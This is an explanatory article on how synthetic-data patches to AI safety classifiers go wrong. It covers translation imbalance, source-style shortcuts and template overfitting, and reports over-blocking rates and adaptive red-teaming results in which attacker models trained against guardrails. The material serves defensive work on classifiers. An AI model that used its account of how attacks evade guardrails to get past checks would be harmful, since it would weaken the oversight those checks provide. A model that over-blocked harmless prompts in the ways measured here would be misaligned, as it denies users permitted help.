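The texts in a patch usually share more than the feature the developer wanted to add. They may all be in one language, come from one generator or have the same label, and the classifier can learn any of these patterns. OpenAI's classifier accidentally learned from tweets to associate "#" with hate, and synthetic examples can create similar unintended associations.

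### Translating only the harmful prompts

Astroware AI's developers found that a classifier trained only on English missed a much larger share of harmful prompts in other languages than in English. To address this, an early HaloGuard design added translations of the harmful training prompts but kept the harmless ones in English. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty, because non-Latin script alone raised the harm score.

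It is easy to make the mistake of adding only harmful texts. The errors that prompt such a patch are all missed harmful texts, so the data seem to lack harmful texts. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 training comments, of which 1,000 are abusive and only five are in Chinese, all acceptable. If it adds Chinese translations of the abusive comments, 1,000 of its 1,005 Chinese comments will be abusive. A classifier that looked only at the script would then give every Chinese comment an abuse score of 0.995.

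Translating 1,000 acceptable comments as well would lower that score to about 0.5. To make abuse no more common among Chinese comments than among English ones, the newspaper would need nine acceptable translations for each abusive one.

The faulty patch would score very well on a test of recall in the new languages, since a classifier that flags all Chinese text catches every harmful prompt in Chinese. The developer also needs to test the classifier on harmless sentences about everyday subjects, translated into each language. If it flags 2% of the English originals and 40% of the Chinese versions, the cause is either the language or bad translation, which a Chinese speaker can check for.

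HaloGuard's developers fixed the fault by translating each harmful prompt together with its harmless twin. As a result, harmless translations grew to 65.6% of the data, and the classifier began to miss more harmful prompts in English. The developers then reduced harmless translations to 44.7% with controls that included a limit of eight examples per subcategory for every language except English.

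Even so, the finished classifiers flag most harmless prompts in some languages:

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False-positive rate, smaller classifier | False-positive rate, larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
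| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 52.6% |

The paper's text compares the smaller classifier's rates with 4.3% for English, the classifier's average on the English benchmarks, but the paper's table gives 22.1% for English. If the table's figure comes from the same test as the other rows, the classifier now does about as well on Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts as on English ones. Non-Latin script alone would then make little difference.

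The developers partly blame the remaining errors on a shortage of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, but the other non-English groups in their table have an even lower harmful share. A low harmful share should also make a classifier more lenient, not stricter. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since each of the five non-English groups averages between 1.3% and 1.7% of the data per language. The base model may be weaker in the Indic and Southeast Asian languages, or the translations may be worse. In either case, it makes sense to add more and cleaner harmless examples close to forbidden subjects, as the developers propose for the Indic languages.

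### Over-blocking after training on attacks

Training a classifier on disguised harmful requests can make it flag harmless prompts that resemble them. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that writes a short reflection on a prompt's intent before giving its verdict. It missed 103 harmful prompts, compared with 291 for the baseline, but its false alarms rose from 34 to 142. All the new false alarms were on prompts that looked like attacks because they used fiction, role-play or the language of computer security. One was a story about a competition at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

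Training on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted examples does not necessarily prevent this. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check an AI agent's actions against written rules, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model wrote new requests, and the checking model trained on equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions, including some it had misjudged. The checking model rates each action from 0 to 4, and only a rating of 4 blocks the action.

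| | Before training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which a forbidden action got through | 19.6% | 8.2% |
| Permitted tasks with a blocked action | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Forbidden actions rated 2 or higher | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Permitted actions rated 2 or higher | 6.6% | 5.3% |

The last two rows show that the untrained model already gave almost every forbidden action a rating of at least 2. Training slightly improved the ratings of permitted actions, but it seems to have mainly turned warnings into blocks. A developer could have achieved some of this without new data by blocking at a lower rating.

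Half the tasks in the test are forbidden, which hides how many permitted tasks the trained model would interrupt if forbidden ones were rare. If 1% of 100,000 tasks involved a forbidden action, the model would stop about 114 more of those and interrupt about 3,900 more permitted tasks. Real permitted tasks may be easier to recognise than those in the test, so the model could interrupt fewer of them.

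Harmless examples can undo much of the damage, and they helped cut the false alarms caused by Sangfor's gambling patch. To produce more difficult examples of this kind, the attacking model in *DACE* (2026) also rewrites harmless prompts to look suspicious without becoming harmful. This exposes cases where the defending model is too strict. Like any generated text, these rewrites need a label check.

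Some over-blocking may come from the classifier's inputs rather than its training data. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) point out that a classifier that receives only the request has no information about whether the chatbot would have answered it safely. A patch cannot add that information. Li and Zhan's classifier, for chatbots that accept images as well as text, reads the chatbot's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be harmful. It lets a risky request through if the chatbot is about to refuse or give a warning. They report far less over-blocking at a similar level of safety.

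### Detecting the generator instead of the harm

If most of the harmful training examples are synthetic and most of the harmless ones are real, a classifier may learn to detect machine writing instead of harm. It may then flag a harmless comment that someone polished with a chatbot and pass a threat full of typos.

Machine-written text can be easy to detect. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) compares texts by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. On one dataset, the average distance was 0.30 between machine-written texts, 0.47 between human-written texts and 1.60 between the two groups. On a second dataset, with texts altered to fool detectors, the distance between the groups was only 0.79. *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that detectors are sensitive to sentence length, adverbs and readability, and overfit to punctuation and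 spacing. A safety classifier trained on synthetic text could pick up the same cues.

In the training data in *Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, all the harmful examples were synthetic and all the harmless ones were real queries. When the researchers had a program improve the instructions for a model that distinguished real texts from synthetic ones, the first revision already changed the task to looking for harmful content. This worked equally well because the two distinctions coincided perfectly in the data. For the same reason, a safety classifier trained on such data could learn to detect synthetic text instead of harmful content.

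They did not measure whether that happened, but one of their results is suspicious. They trained a classifier to detect off-topic questions and tested it on 200 real queries, 46 of them off-topic. With training examples from a single pass through the generator, its accuracy was 73% and its F1, averaged over both labels, was 0.45. Those figures imply that it caught only one or two of the 46. With examples refined to look more like real queries, its F1 was 0.66, which implies that it caught about 21. A style shortcut would explain the first result, since real off-topic queries lack the generator's style. Another possible explanation is that the first set of examples covered the wrong subjects.

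A developer can check for this shortcut in two steps:

1. Take real and synthetic texts with the same label, and train a simple classifier to predict the source from the text alone. An AUROC near 0.5 on fresh texts means that it found no difference in style. Mixing labels would spoil the test, because the content could then reveal the source.
2. If the AUROC is high, run the safety classifier on human-written and machine-written texts of each label. The first step shows only that the shortcut is available, while this one shows whether the safety classifier uses it.

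The invented results below would be a clear sign of the shortcut:

| | Written by people | Written by the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 2% | 19% |
| Threats flagged | 58% | 97% |

The fix is to generate the examples for both labels in the same way, as HaloGuard's developers did when they modeled both prompts in each matched pair on one real prompt. Adding human-written threats would also help, because the classifier could no longer identify threats just by detecting machine writing.

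### Fixing the template but not the problem

A patch made from templates can teach the classifier about the templates and little else. After training on "The black blanket is selfish" and forty similar sentences, it may accept any object in that sentence pattern but still flag "She wrapped herself in a black blanket". A test that used new sentences from the same template would miss this fault.

To detect a fix that works mainly on the template's wording, the developer can keep some templates out of training and ask another writer to express the same ideas in their own words. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) similarly measures how much AUROC classifiers that read a model's activations lose when reworded requests replace the originals. For a patch, the old version should be tested too. If the false-positive rate falls from 40% to 2% on template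 sentences but only from 38% to 30% on free rewordings, most of the fix is confined to the template.

No experiment seems to isolate this effect in a patched safety classifier, but indirect evidence suggests that it is real. OpenAI's balanced template data did not fully remove the bias it targeted, and the text-matching rules that Peng and colleagues tested lost much more of their effect on unseen variants than a retrained classifier did. The fix is to add freely reworded examples from several writers or generators to the patch until the gap between the two tests closes.

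### What the generator gets wrong or will not write

A generator can pass its own biases on to the examples it produces. In the Alan Turing Institute report *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024) warn that adding synthetic texts about an under-represented group may not remove a bias, because the generator may be biased about that group. They recommend checking both the generator and its output, and recording where each text came from so that generated texts are not used to generate more, which would distort the data further each time.

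*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that when classifiers were trained on labels from a language model, removing low-confidence labels or combining several annotations recovered only 60–75% of the performance lost by not using human labels. For example, if a classifier had an F1 of 0.90 with human labels and 0.80 with the model's, these methods would raise the 0.80 to between 0.86 and 0.875.

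A classifier can also learn from a generator's refusals to associate refusal with the label "harmless". In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng and colleagues explain that developers often have a safety-trained model write the harmless answers to harmful requests and a model without safety training write the harmful ones. The safety-trained model mostly refuses, so most of these harmless answers are refusals. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "harmless".

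Classifiers trained on this dataset or a similar one relied on refusal wording far more than two classifiers trained on data from Aegis 2.0. Aegis 2.0 includes 5,200 synthetic harmless answers with more variety, such as explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This suggests that varied answers help reduce the reliance on refusal wording, but the classifiers also differed in other ways.

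Models that check the training data can also create gaps. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check that translations of harmful prompts kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers did not check harmless translations this way, so keeping the check would have left the training data with many harmless Amharic prompts and almost no harmful ones. The classifier might then have learned to treat Amharic as safe, the reverse of its error with Chinese. The developers turned the check off for Amharic and some other African languages.

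Before training, a developer can look for such gaps by comparing the number of texts requested with the number accepted for each kind, language and label. If a generator delivers all 200 insults requested but only 30 of 200 threats that mention a weapon, the patch has too few of those threats. The 30 may also be unusually mild, so somebody should read them. A different generator, human writers or real examples can fill the gap.

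### Whether repeated patching converges

In HaloGuard's work on languages, each batch of translations fixed one fault and caused another.

Defending a model is harder when the attacker learns. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other in three runs. The attacker's median success rate rose from 4.2% over its first three updates to 40.1% over its last three, even while the defender was also training. But the attacker had 24 updates in each run and the defender only 12. The researchers stopped partly for budget reasons, so the runs do not show where the success rate would have settled.

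The argument for continuing to patch is that failures can become harder to find or less serious even if they never run out. Ziegler and colleagues saw both effects with human attackers. *CHASE* reports a similar pattern for a chatbot trained over three rounds. The attacker, which was also being trained, succeeded in 51%, 62% and then 76% of cases. But its successes became less convincing (from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5), and a score that also takes their quality into account fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Judged by the success rate alone, the chatbot would have seemed to be getting worse.

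Later rounds of patching can preserve the gains from earlier ones. *RvB* (2026) tested four successive versions of a guardrail. The share of new attacks it blocked rose from 0% to 45%, so more than half still succeeded in the last round. Later versions also did better on the attacks from earlier rounds, and false positives stayed very low.

Elsewhere, stronger protection came with more over-blocking. Shang and colleagues compared ten rounds in which the attacker kept a fixed collection of strategies with ten in which it added new ones. Adding strategies cut successful attacks by 24% on scenarios similar to those in training, from about 58 to 44 of the 535 test tasks, but raised over-blocking by 0.75 percentage points, so about four more permitted tasks were blocked. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) describes repeated rounds of training for a model that accepts images and text. On one benchmark,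 the repeated rounds lowered the attack success rate from 2.6% to 0.6% but raised the refusal rate for ordinary questions from 0.3% to 0.8%.

These experiments support continued patching, but most of them test defenses for a chatbot or an agent, so the evidence for ordinary text classifiers is thinner. None shows that the failures eventually stop, so a developer needs a reason to stop patching other than running out of failures. One reason is that, at the real base rate, another round would add more false alarms than its extra catches are worth.

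Later rounds of training can reopen old weaknesses, depending partly on which attacks the developer keeps. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every earlier version of the attacker, because training only against the newest can bring back faults that older ones exposed. It also scores the guardrail separately on harmless tasks, since a guardrail that rejected everything would otherwise score best. A developer can also collect new attacks against each version of a language model, as *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes, which can reveal weaknesses that earlier updates introduced.

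FORK revises written rules instead of training data, so it is only indirect evidence about patches. After four rounds, attacks on unseen tasks succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% without a guardrail. How much the rules interfered with legitimate work depended on which model applied them. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.8% of harmless tasks both without a guardrail and when Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rules, but 81.8% when the smaller Qwen3-32B applied them.
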